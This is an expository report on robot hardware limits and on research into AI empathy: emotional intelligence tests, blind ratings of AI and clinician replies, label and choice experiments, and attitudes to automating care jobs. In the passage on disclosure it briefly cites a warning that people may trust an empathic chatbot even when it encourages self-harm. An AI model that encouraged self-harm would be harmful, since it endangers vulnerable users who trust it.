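The harm a falling robot can do depends on its weight. The Atlas that Hyundai tested weighs 90 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 800 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from eight metres. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and would release about a third as much, which is a good reason to make a home robot light. Factories can keep people away from the machine, as Amazon does with Vulcan. Agility is developing its next Digit to work more safely in spaces it shares with people.

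Batteries are a smaller problem. Atlas runs for about four hours and can change its own battery in under three minutes, so a factory with spare batteries loses about 1 percent of the working day. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) reports the maker's figure of about four hours for NEO, which is enough for an evening's chores. The best four-legged robots run for only two hours, which is a bigger limitation when inspecting a remote pipeline.

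### Why robot hands are hard to build

Kelleher, whose company is trying humanoids from three makers, says businesses need better hands rather than Olympic-level humanoids (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*). Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics told IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off". The magazine concluded that hands with everything packed into human size come out fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations (quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*).

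It is hard to make a robot finger stronger without also making it thicker, slower or less sensitive to touch. If a fingertip is 8 centimetres from its knuckle, and a cable bends the finger by pulling 1 centimetre from the joint's axis, the cable has to pull eight times as hard as the fingertip presses. For the fingertip to press with 50 newtons, the cable must pull with 400, about the weight of 40 kilograms, and the parts inside the finger must take that load thousands of times a day. A thicker finger gives the cable better leverage but will not fit into tight spaces. High gearing lets a small motor exert more force, but it slows the finger, and friction in the gears makes light touches hard to detect.

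Designers can also choose where to put the motors. One hand shown in Shanghai in July 2026 weighs 290 grams and grips with 500 newtons because its motors sit outside the hand and pull on cables, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026). Another has a motor at each of its 20 joints and weighs 740 grams. Cables stretch and wear, while motors in the fingers add weight that the arm has to swing.

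Several of these hands match or exceed the 20 to 22 independent movements of a human hand, so the number of joints is no longer the obstacle. Durability is harder to show at an exhibition, because a hand working at the pace Amazon expects of Vulcan would close about 2.2 million times a year.

Boston Dynamics gives its robot hands fewer than five fingers to make them more reliable. An earlier Atlas hand had only three, and Rodriguez says in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that unnecessary fingers lower reliability and raise costs. The hand the company showed in October 2026 has four fingers and 13 independent movements. Its engineers left out the little finger to keep the hand simple and reliable in mass production, according to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. The hand can still drill holes in wood and tighten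 nuts with its fingertips, according to 김 (2026) in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*.

Vulcan's paddles and Stretch's suction can handle boxes and shopping without fingers. But It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* lists tasks that need fingers, such as turning an object within the hand, holding long thin things firmly, and using tools made for people. Plumbers spend much of their day on these tasks.

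### Which obstacles might last

Most of these obstacles are ordinary engineering problems. Spare batteries already solve the power problem in factories, lighter bodies reduce the harm from falls, and hands are improving in strength, weight and touch at the same time. The roboticists Quanta Magazine interviewed disagreed about what robots lack, but none thought robots needed a breakthrough in materials such as artificial muscle.

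Variety is the hardest obstacle. Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck, and Robert Playter, as chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told The Robot Report that the remaining work is difficult to automate "because the tasks vary so much". In an early sign of progress, one Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen. More data and better general models should help further, so this looks like a reliability limit, though it may last a long time. Self-driving cars took about 12 years to go from impressive rides to a general taxi service, and a home has more kinds of object than a street.

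Warehouse operators may never find it worth paying to automate the last 1 percent of handwork, even if engineers could. Each remaining item that a robot can't grip is rarer than the last but costs about as much to solve, and a person nearby can pick it up. Aaron Parness, who led the team that built Vulcan, told an interviewer, "I don't believe in 100% automation." In Spokane, Vulcan left a quarter of the item types to people.

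## Emotional tests and blind ratings of written replies

It is harder to count the times a machine misjudges someone's feelings than the parcels it drops. Researchers have mostly either given AI models written tests with an answer key or asked people to compare AI and human replies without knowing who wrote which. AI models usually beat people on both. They do worse on tasks closer to attunement, such as spotting a feeling that someone is hiding or knowing when to stay quiet.

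### Tests with an answer key

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original validation studies.

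| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | name the emotion that someone in a short story most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | name the two emotions mixed together in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | choose the best action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | choose what to think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | choose how to treat an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

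In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief. In a GECo Management question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The options range from cancelling the meeting and having coffee with him to telling him the meeting is extremely important.

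The size of the models' lead is uncertain because the human scores came from older studies, mostly of students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests to 467 people recruited online, using shortened versions of two tests, the average score was 62 percent. The answer keys also come partly from theory. In GECo Management, a theory of conflict management determines the right answers, and each of its five strategies is correct in four of the 20 questions. Someone who always responded kindly, for example by staying with a crying colleague, would therefore get most of the questions wrong, while a model trained on text about the theory has an advantage.

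The questions for three of the tests are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But memory cannot fully explain their performance, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 88 percent of its 105 new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. People found the new versions as hard as the old ones overall, though one was much easier than its original and another much harder.

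Other tests have given mixed results. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had perfect scores on a test about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. But *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models did much worse than people on EmoBench, a 2024 set of questions on understanding and using emotions. Better models may explain part of the difference, and easier questions the rest.

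### Hidden feelings, timing and what people want

All five of Schlegel's tests were text-based. GECo has another part in which people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues, but the researchers did not use it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) adds that test-takers earn STEU points for naming an emotion, whether or not they would then do anything helpful. The STEU also relies on Western norms about showing feelings, and people judged some of the answers scored as wrong to be reasonable.

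Models have more trouble identifying feelings that are not openly expressed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models in Chinese and English. In English, GPT-5 identified openly expressed emotions 60 percent of the time and hidden ones 32 percent of the time. No model got more than 38 percent of the hidden ones right. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what to change, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt wronged, but the correct answer in the key is dislike or dissatisfaction. Some people might agree with the models here, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to write a fair key for hidden feelings.

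Knowing when to respond is harder still. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 1,000 questions about videos of people in everyday situations. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 86 percent right overall, but on questions about whether to speak, wait, listen or stay out of it, the best commercial model got only 67 percent. All 17 models scored lowest on these timing questions when the scoring took their reasons into account. In half of the cases where a model chose the right moment, the video contradicted its reasons or gave them little support, compared with 8 percent for other correct multiple-choice answers. Another AI model judged the reasons, so these percentages are approximate. Timing is a large part of attunement, because a nurse who correctly works out that a patient is frightened can still do harm by carrying on with her explanation.

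*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) asked people what they felt and preferred, whereas all of these other tests rely on experts or a theory to decide what a person feels or needs. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with AI models, reported changes in their own mood, and compared three versions of each reply: the original, a revised one and one they drafted themselves. Eleven other model runs then predicted which reply the person preferred. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For five of the eleven runs, the predicted rankings had a slight negative correlation with the participants' own. The models were almost equally good at naming the emotions, so their scores on that skill did not show which could predict the kind of reply a person wanted. Eleven participants are too few to represent the public,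 but they judged replies to their own words, which is rare in this research.

### Rating replies without knowing the author

People who tell a chatbot about a bad day usually want a good reply more than a correct label for their mood. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four versions of the standard rating experiment, with 556 raters in total.

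The researchers wrote ten stories, five happy and five sad. Ten people recruited online replied to all of them, and seven judges picked the five most compassionate writers. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each story. Each rater then saw one human reply and one AI reply, scored both for compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the one that answered the story better.

In the first experiment, the AI replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the human replies 3.50. The AI replies' lead was more than twice as large for sad stories as for happy ones. In the second experiment, raters who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each reply chose the AI reply 68 percent of the time.

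The third experiment replaced the online writers with five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Raters who did not know who wrote each reply chose the AI's reply 74 percent of the time. When raters did know, they still preferred the AI's replies, but by a smaller margin. In a separate comparison, the trained volunteers did no better than the selected online writers.

However, crisis volunteers train for phone calls, learning to use their voice, let a caller talk and ask what has happened since. None of these skills helps in a single written reply to an invented story. The experiment also had 247 raters but only five volunteers, so it gives good evidence about how those five write but much weaker evidence about crisis workers in general.

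### AI against health professionals

Howcroft and colleagues, whose review found AI ahead in 13 of 15 studies, included only questions from real patients, taken from sources such as emails, hospital messages and Reddit posts. They could pool 13 of the studies, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.87 in AI's favour. An SMD is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings.

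An SMD becomes easier to picture as the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human one. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the calculation is:

- Average lead of the AI reply: 0.87 spreads
- Spread of the difference between two random replies: √(1² + 1²) = 1.41
- Distance of the average from a tie: 0.87 ÷ 1.41 = 0.62
- Share of a bell curve above that point on the losing side: 73 percent

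If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50 percent. The 73 percent is close to the result of the comparison with crisis volunteers, in which raters chose AI 74 percent of the time. Allowing for random error, the true pooled SMD plausibly lies between 0.54 and 1.20, which corresponds to a chance of 65 to 80 percent.

The average hides large differences between studies, though. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to seven of them.

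| Patients' questions | Human writers | SMD | Chance that AI's reply rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| complaints to a hospital | patient relations officers | 2.08 | 93% |
| health questions on Reddit | doctors answering for free | 1.91 | 91% |
| mental health questions on Reddit | licensed professionals | 0.97 | 75% |
| outpatient queries | reception nurses | 0.79 | 71% |
| messages to their own clinic | doctors, nurses and other staff | 0.48 | 63% |
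| neurology emails | neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| dermatology messages | dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |

The other study in which people beat AI also concerned dermatology. It used Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, and researchers counted empathic statements instead of asking for a score. The model, which had not been told to write with empathy, made fewer such statements than the dermatologists overall but more that expressed compassion.

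*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pools recent papers and preprints on AI empathy. It accompanies the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, in which Ong and his coauthors conclude that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language. The coauthors include Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry, so supporters and critics of empathic AI agree about the ratings but not about how much they matter.

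### How fair are the comparisons?

Staff answered their own patients, with the medical records in front of them, in only two of the 15 studies. These are the clinic messages and the dermatology messages in the table, and both results are less favourable to AI than the pooled average. This makes sense, because someone who knows that a patient's last biopsy was a false alarm can mention it. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but most of the others compared AI with health professionals who didn't know the patients.

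Fourteen of the 15 studies used their own measures, often a single question such as how empathetic a reply was from 1 to 5. The neurology study used CARE, a ten-question scale that researchers had already tested on medical consultations. That study found the smallest AI lead of any pooled study, 1.4 points on a scale from 10 to 50, but it covered four common emails, so the small lead may be due more to the emails than to the scale.

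The raters in every study were judging replies to other people's questions, and their ratings varied by group. In a study of lupus, a disease of the immune system, patients rated GPT-4's English replies above the specialists' by 1.3 points out of 10, while rheumatologists saw almost no difference. For the Chinese replies, rheumatologists rated GPT-4 clearly higher, while patients saw little difference. In one of the dermatology studies, doctors significantly preferred the human replies, but laypeople did not. Someone who had just asked about her own test results might judge the replies differently from any of these groups.

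AI's replies also tend to be longer, which probably explains part of their lead in empathy ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, raters found ChatGPT's full replies more empathic than the surgical team's, but its short replies had no statistically significant lead. Comparing replies of different lengths is unfair as a test of skill with words, but it does reflect what patients receive. Three thoughtful paragraphs give a patient more than one hurried line, and a surgeon with a full clinic cannot write that much to everyone.

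The human writers' effort matters too. Doctors who answer strangers on Reddit for free have little reason to polish their replies, and AI had one of its biggest leads over them. Ovsyannikova's team made a fairer comparison by choosing the best of its online writers and recruiting trained volunteers, and AI still won. Researchers could run a stronger test by paying experienced counsellors to spend as long as they like on a written reply the same length as the AI's, then asking the person who told the story to judge. Until someone does, blind ratings show that AI writes better short replies than most people do in practice, but not that it would beat people doing their best.

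### Which kind of empathy do raters see?

A single question about empathy mixes together understanding, sharing and caring. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured them separately for advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. The researchers used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, and chose the ones that earlier judges had found most humanlike, so that an obvious AI style would not give the game away. One group of raters received no information about the authors. Their average scores out of 5 were:

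| | People's advice | GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Seems to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive) | 3.58 | 4.11 |
| Seems to have felt or lived through something similar (affective) | 3.47 | 3.30 |
| Seems motivated to engage with the friend (motivational) | 3.95 | 4.27 |

Across the whole experiment, GPT-4 had a clear lead for understanding and caring, and neither side had a reliable lead for shared experience. This fits the argument that machines lack affective empathy better than the overall ratings do, since a model can only invent the kind of evidence a person gives by writing "when my own marriage ended". But the difference was small, and GPT-4 scored above the middle of the scale for shared experience despite never having had a relationship, so even the appearance of a shared past is fairly easy to produce in writing.

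### When sympathy sounds like a template

Raters in these experiments read only a few AI replies, while someone who writes to a chatbot every night will see the same phrases repeatedly. Lv and colleagues measured how often models opened with lines such as "I understand how you feel", closed with lines such as "I'm here to listen", or expressed sympathy in bullet points. The models that relied on stock phrases consistently got lower ratings. If someone writes that the cat they have had for three years has gone missing, the reply "I'm sorry, you must be very upset" correctly identifies the feeling but doesn't mention the cat.

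The same study gives a better example of the difference. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. She mentioned that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The reply from Doubao, a Chinese model, recognized the comparison that hurt her. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication techniques and a list of options.

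GPT-5 had some of the best scores on the part of the test with an answer key, but it came last of the nine models in Chinese conversation. In English, it won only 1.4 percent of its non-tied comparisons with Kimi-k2, which had a lower test score. So knowing about emotions and replying well to them are partly separate skills, even in text. Newer models may not keep the lead that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had over health professionals, because an update can make a model more knowledgeable but its replies more impersonal.

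These results show that people rate formulaic sympathy lower, but showing that a person tires of it over weeks would require following the same people for that long.

### Averaging and placebos

Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton thinks AI's high ratings have an ordinary explanation. He told the Association for Psychological Science that it resembles the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of a cow's weight at a livestock fair, and their average was remarkably close to the truth because the high guesses offset the low ones. If each guess is typically off by 50 kilograms in a random direction, the average of 100 independent guesses is typically off by 50 ÷ √100 = 5 kilograms.

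Thornton argues that language models do something similar with sympathy, because they learn from the words of millions of people consoling one another. One friend may change the subject and another may start talking about her own divorce, but a model that has learned from both is more likely to reproduce the kind words they have in common. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he said. In this view, a blind rating compares a crisis volunteer's reply with one drawn from the efforts of many people, so it is not surprising when raters prefer the model's.

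Schlegel and colleagues' results fit this account. Questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.46, as one would expect if the models had learned about emotions from people. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so a bad habit that most people share, such as offering advice too early, will remain. Hu and colleagues saw this in a group of models. On the timing questions, the most common answer among eight commercial models was right 58 percent of the time, worse than the best single model, because the models often made the same mistake.

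Averaging also can't explain why models differ so much. They all learn from huge collections of human writing, yet raters overwhelmingly preferred Kimi-k2's replies to GPT-5's. Much of that difference probably comes from later training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer they want. Lv and colleagues suspect that this stage also teaches models to rely on templates.

Even if Thornton is right about where the skill comes from, his argument concerns how much credit the machine deserves rather than its ability, since the grieving reader gets the same words. It does suggest a practical way to combine manners learned from many people with one person's knowledge. Howcroft and colleagues propose that clinicians draft a message using the facts they know about the patient, and that AI then improve the tone.

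Thornton's paper, subtitled *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, also compares AI empathy to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. The comparison implies that an AI reply can bring real comfort even though people are wrong to assume that somebody who cares is behind it. It also raises an old ethical problem, since a doctor who gives a placebo often has to mislead the patient.

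The placebo comparison works only if the benefit comes from the caring person and the words have no effect of their own. Inzlicht and his colleagues would probably disagree, because they think expressions of empathy can themselves make people feel understood. The benchmarks give them some support. Lv's raters compared models only with other models, and the people in Lubrano's conversations knew they were talking to an AI, yet both groups clearly preferred some replies to others. Believing that a human was listening can't explain those preferences, so the wording must matter too.

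## What changes when people know or choose the source

Both the wording of a reply and its stated source affect how it makes people feel. Psychologists have studied the effect of the source by changing it while keeping the words the same, and by letting people choose who replies to them.

### The same words under two names

Some experiments change only the label saying who wrote a reply. Others also change who actually wrote it, so researchers can measure the effects of the words and the label separately.

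In an early experiment of this kind by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024, *AI can help people feel heard*), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from another person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people rated replies lower when they were labeled as AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with nine studies and 6,282 people. In a typical study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought that another participant had written theirs. Those who believed that a person had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative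 ones, than those who believed that an AI had. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

In one of these studies, replies labelled as human outscored those labelled as AI by a standardised mean difference of 0.34. This means a random reply with a human label had about a 60 percent chance of outscoring one with an AI label. In blind ratings, AI's replies had a 73 percent chance of outscoring health professionals' replies. The label therefore seems to matter less than AI's advantage in wording, although the two figures come from different kinds of experiment.

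Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger effect, 0.47. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, had no part in the original research, so the replication is useful independent support.

### Which kinds of empathy lose most

Rubin's coauthor Anat Perry argues that empathy matters because it demands something of the giver. If so, an AI label should lower ratings most for replies that claim to share a feeling or to care. The team tested this by prompting the model to emphasise one kind of empathy at a time. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed understanding got almost the same rating whether people thought a person or an AI had written them. Replies that expressed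 shared feeling or concern got higher ratings when people thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern with replies that combined all three kinds. A general dislike of machines would not explain this well, since it should also lower the ratings for understanding.

### A weaker effect among onlookers

Festor and colleagues found much less evidence of a label effect when people rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the AI label lowered the average score on every measure, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly, and suspected that the label had been too easy to miss.

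They then repeated the experiment with 500 people and put the label, with a picture of a person or a robot, on every page. This time the AI label lowered scores for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 and for shared experience from 3.41 to 3.08. Its effects on understanding and caring did not meet the researchers' strict standard for ruling out chance. The real author affected quality scores about twice as much as the label did, with GPT-4's advice scoring 4.05 and people's 3.46.

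The first experiment also shows what happens when the labels are true:

| Average score out of 5 | People's advice, labelled human | GPT-4's advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Understanding | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Shared experience | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Caring | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Honest labelling therefore left GPT-4 ahead on everything except shared experience. Ovsyannikova's raters also still preferred AI's replies when they knew the source.

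Raters in both studies judged replies to somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants had just written about their own lives. Someone reading advice to a hypothetical friend has little reason to mind whether the author cares. Festor and colleagues likewise note that people in acute need, such as palliative care patients, may be more reluctant to accept empathy from a machine.

### When nobody says who wrote it

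A company could try to avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI, but people may suspect it anyway. Some of Rubin's participants believed that the person replying to them had used AI, although nobody had suggested it. The more strongly they believed this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. It is unclear whether suspicion lowered their ratings, because people who found a reply cold may then have guessed that AI helped write it. Zhao found no clear effect of suspicion, but her sample may have been too small to detect one.

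If suspicion lowers the value of a message, undisclosed AI use also harms people who write their own. A man who spends an evening on a letter to his widowed aunt may get less credit for it if she assumes he used a chatbot. Suspicion would also weaken the case for having clinicians draft messages and letting AI improve the tone, because patients would get warmer messages but might not believe the warmth is sincere.

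Telling people they are talking to an AI is fairer, but it may not protect them. Festor and colleagues warn that people who know this may still see the AI as empathic and trust it, including when it encourages self-harm. An AI label that lowers a score out of five by 0.3 points is unlikely to stop someone from becoming attached to a chatbot.

### Letting people choose

In label experiments, researchers assign people a source, but in ordinary life people choose whom to turn to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave people that choice. In three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In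 the last study, participants described six events from their own lives and chose who should reply to each, knowing they would later get real replies to two of them.

| Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults recruited online, average age 37 | student assistants | 57.1% | 25% | 0.89 |
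| 196 students, average age 19 | student assistants | 57.8% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 195 students, average age 19 | highly rated writers and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults recruited online, average age 38, with their own experiences | one online writer per person | 58.4% | 26% | 0.26 |

People preferred human replies in every study but rated the AI replies they chose more highly. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". AI's lead was much smaller against better writers, and it had no reliable lead over them in how authentic a reply felt or how connected people felt to the responder.

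The ratings don't allow a fair comparison between the sources, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. People may have picked AI for situations where they expected it to do well. Low expectations could also have raised AI's scores. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expect less empathy from AI than from humans, and that real conversations with AI exceeded expectations more often than conversations with people did.

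### What a 60/40 split shows

Participants chose the human 58 percent of the time on average, which is a mild preference. People who would never accept sympathy from a machine would have chosen the human every time, and few seem to have done so. The choice was also free and quick, so participants could try AI out of curiosity and return to the human deck a minute later. The result therefore does not measure how much people would pay or how long they would wait for a human reply.

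Nor does it show that the population contains a human camp and an AI camp. Suppose that each of the 196 students had exactly the same 57.8 percent chance of choosing the human on every one of 20 trials. Chance alone would then produce roughly this result:

- 68 percent would mostly choose the human
- 14 percent would split their choices evenly
- 18 percent would mostly choose AI

The actual figures were 69, 14 and 16 percent, so the students who mostly chose AI may have had the same preferences as everyone else. For the adults, the same calculation predicts that 19 percent would mostly choose AI in the first study and 20 percent in the last. The actual shares were slightly higher, at 25 and 26 percent, which suggests that a small group of adults probably does lean towards AI.

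Young people did not favour AI in these studies. The students were about half the age of the adults and chose AI less often, though they differed in other ways too, such as taking part for course credit. Festor and colleagues found no effect of age on ratings, but people with a more positive attitude to AI rated all the advice higher. Zhao's participants were much older than Rubin's and showed a larger label effect, but the two studies also used different models. Daryl Cameron, one of Wenger's coauthors, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that frequent users of AI do not seem more willing to choose its empathy.

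The choice studies also complicate the argument about effort. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and the link was stronger for human replies, as Perry would expect. But they thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how detailed the text was. Either way, people do not seem to automatically discount a machine's words for being easy to produce.

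### Waiting for a human

Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one. Nautilus reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply, and the other 60 percent took the chatbot's immediately. According to *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper, the length of the wait did not affect people's choices, and some would wait just to have a person read what they had written.

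The experiment cannot have made anyone wait two years, so these choices are better evidence of what people value than of how patient they are. Someone who wants comfort tonight gets none from a stranger who will read her story in two years, but she does get the knowledge that another person will learn what happened to her, which a better chatbot could not provide.

Those who chose to wait said they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Most people took the AI reply when the human one was delayed, whereas most choices in Wenger's studies, where both were equally easy to get, went to the human. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a preference of this size could easily give way to convenience.

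### When people would rather have a machine

A listener that cannot think badly of you can be appealing. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a short account of Wenger's studies, gives the example of an academic who praised her new paper to colleagues before a journal rejected it. She is too embarrassed to tell them, and her other friends may not see why it matters, so she tells ChatGPT.

Raveendhran and Foulk tested this idea in six studies with 3,341 employed American adults, focusing on small hurts such as rude remarks and slights. In the first three studies, people worried less about being judged negatively when support came from AI rather than a human, and this improved their well-being. In the simulated conversations, this was true whether the human was a coworker or a stranger.

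The belief that AI feels nothing can therefore make "I feel your pain" less convincing, but it can also help people admit something shameful. However, these studies measured only how people said they felt right after the conversation, and did not cover serious distress or longer-term support.

### Jobs people want to keep for humans

A person who is happy to confide in a chatbot might still object if a school replaced its counsellor with one. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of 2,357 American adults by Simon Friis and James Riley, covering 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of jobs twice, once with AI as it is now and once with an imagined AI that could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Friis and Riley also measured how far participants thought using AI in a job was morally wrong whatever the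 benefits.

People supported automating 30 percent of occupations with current AI and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance and would fade if AI improved. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, people were ambivalent about or opposed to automating the other 42 percent, and had strong moral objections to automating about 12 percent.

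Those 12 percent come to about 113 occupations, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. By contrast, people were willing to see AI replace cashiers and conveyor operators before it could do their jobs.

The totals are more reliable than the result for any single job. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post with the paper's summary, reports 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If 25 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the true share of yes answers could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The 12 percent is a share of occupations, not workers, so it doesn't show how much of the workforce has this protection.

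### Care work and manual work

According to Harvard's account, the jobs that people want to reserve for humans have caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership in common. These jobs have little to do with difficult handwork. Athletes and artists need great physical skill, but audiences also care that a person is performing, so a robot that outran every sprinter would probably not replace sprinting as a sport.

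For most manual work, the customer wants the result. If a robot could fix a leaking pipe quickly, safely and cheaply, few households would miss the plumber for long. Some might miss the conversation, and people do pay extra for handmade bread or furniture, which may be why participants were ambivalent about automating bakers. But customers' preference for a human protects plumbers much less than it protects childcare workers, and plumbers' jobs depend mainly on robots remaining unreliable.

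Many care jobs combine physical and emotional work. A nurse lifts a patient, changes his dressing and calms him down, and calming him may be the only one of these tasks he would object to a machine doing. People would probably accept dividing the work this way, since 94 percent of those surveyed favoured using current AI to help people do their jobs. Hospitals would still need nurses, but perhaps fewer of them.

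Opposition to replacing therapists has not kept people from using AI for support themselves. The Association for Psychological Science reports that nearly a quarter of American adults have used it for emotional support or mental health advice. Someone can use a chatbot at midnight and still want human therapists to exist. But an employer or health service short of money may give more weight to what people use than to what they say in a survey.

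### Will the preference last?

This may be a fading prejudice. Wenger and colleagues note that people also resist AI advice on social issues, dating and moral dilemmas, so some of the penalty may be ordinary distrust of algorithms, which good experiences with AI seem to reduce. Festor and colleagues suggest that the weak label effect they found might reflect a real change as people get used to friendly AI-generated text.

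The timing of the studies does not support that explanation. Festor and colleagues had finished collecting their data by the time Rubin's paper appeared, and Zhao ran the replication afterwards and found a larger effect than the original. The difference between onlookers and people who had shared their own experiences explains the results better. None of these experiments retested the same people a year later, which would be the best way to find out whether the preference is fading.

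The case that people are responding to something real rests on the reasons they give for waiting for a human. The expectation that a human would understand better is the most vulnerable reason, because AI's replies usually score higher for understanding. Experience could correct that expectation, and the preference based on it should then weaken. But if machines feel nothing, people who want someone who shares the feeling or cares are making no mistake, and using a chatbot more often would not give them a reason to change their minds. Labels matter most for shared feeling and care, which suggests that this part of the preference is substantial.

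The label experiments probably understate how much a human source matters, because their human writers were anonymous strangers and the experiments could not measure what friendship adds. Cameron told Penn State that he might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows him well, such as a best friend who is "not the greatest empathizer".

This limit on acceptance could therefore remain however much the models improve, at least among friends and in jobs that people think of as care. It could still weaken if people come to believe that AI systems feel something, or if a generation that grew up with them cares less about the difference. Riley points out that people may also become less accepting, since it is easy to approve of automation while it is hypothetical.

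Even a lasting preference for humans protects human work only where people can find and afford a human. Joshua Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when people don't have that choice. A caller who has waited an hour for a helpline may hang up and open a chatbot, even if they would prefer a person.

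## Conversations, therapy and companionship over time

Someone who opens a chatbot after an hour on hold will usually send more than one message, so the chatbot has to detect whether its first answer helped and adjust if it didn't. A test of a single reply cannot measure this. Studies of whole conversations, courses of treatment and weeks of companionship come closer to testing attunement.

### Calming anger and fear

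University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 people that measured how supportive messages seemed and how they changed people's feelings. ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and ordinary people wrote the messages for everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers did not tell participants who had written each message. In situations that caused anger or fear, AI's messages seemed more supportive and left people feeling calmer or happier. For sadness, AI and human messages worked equally well.

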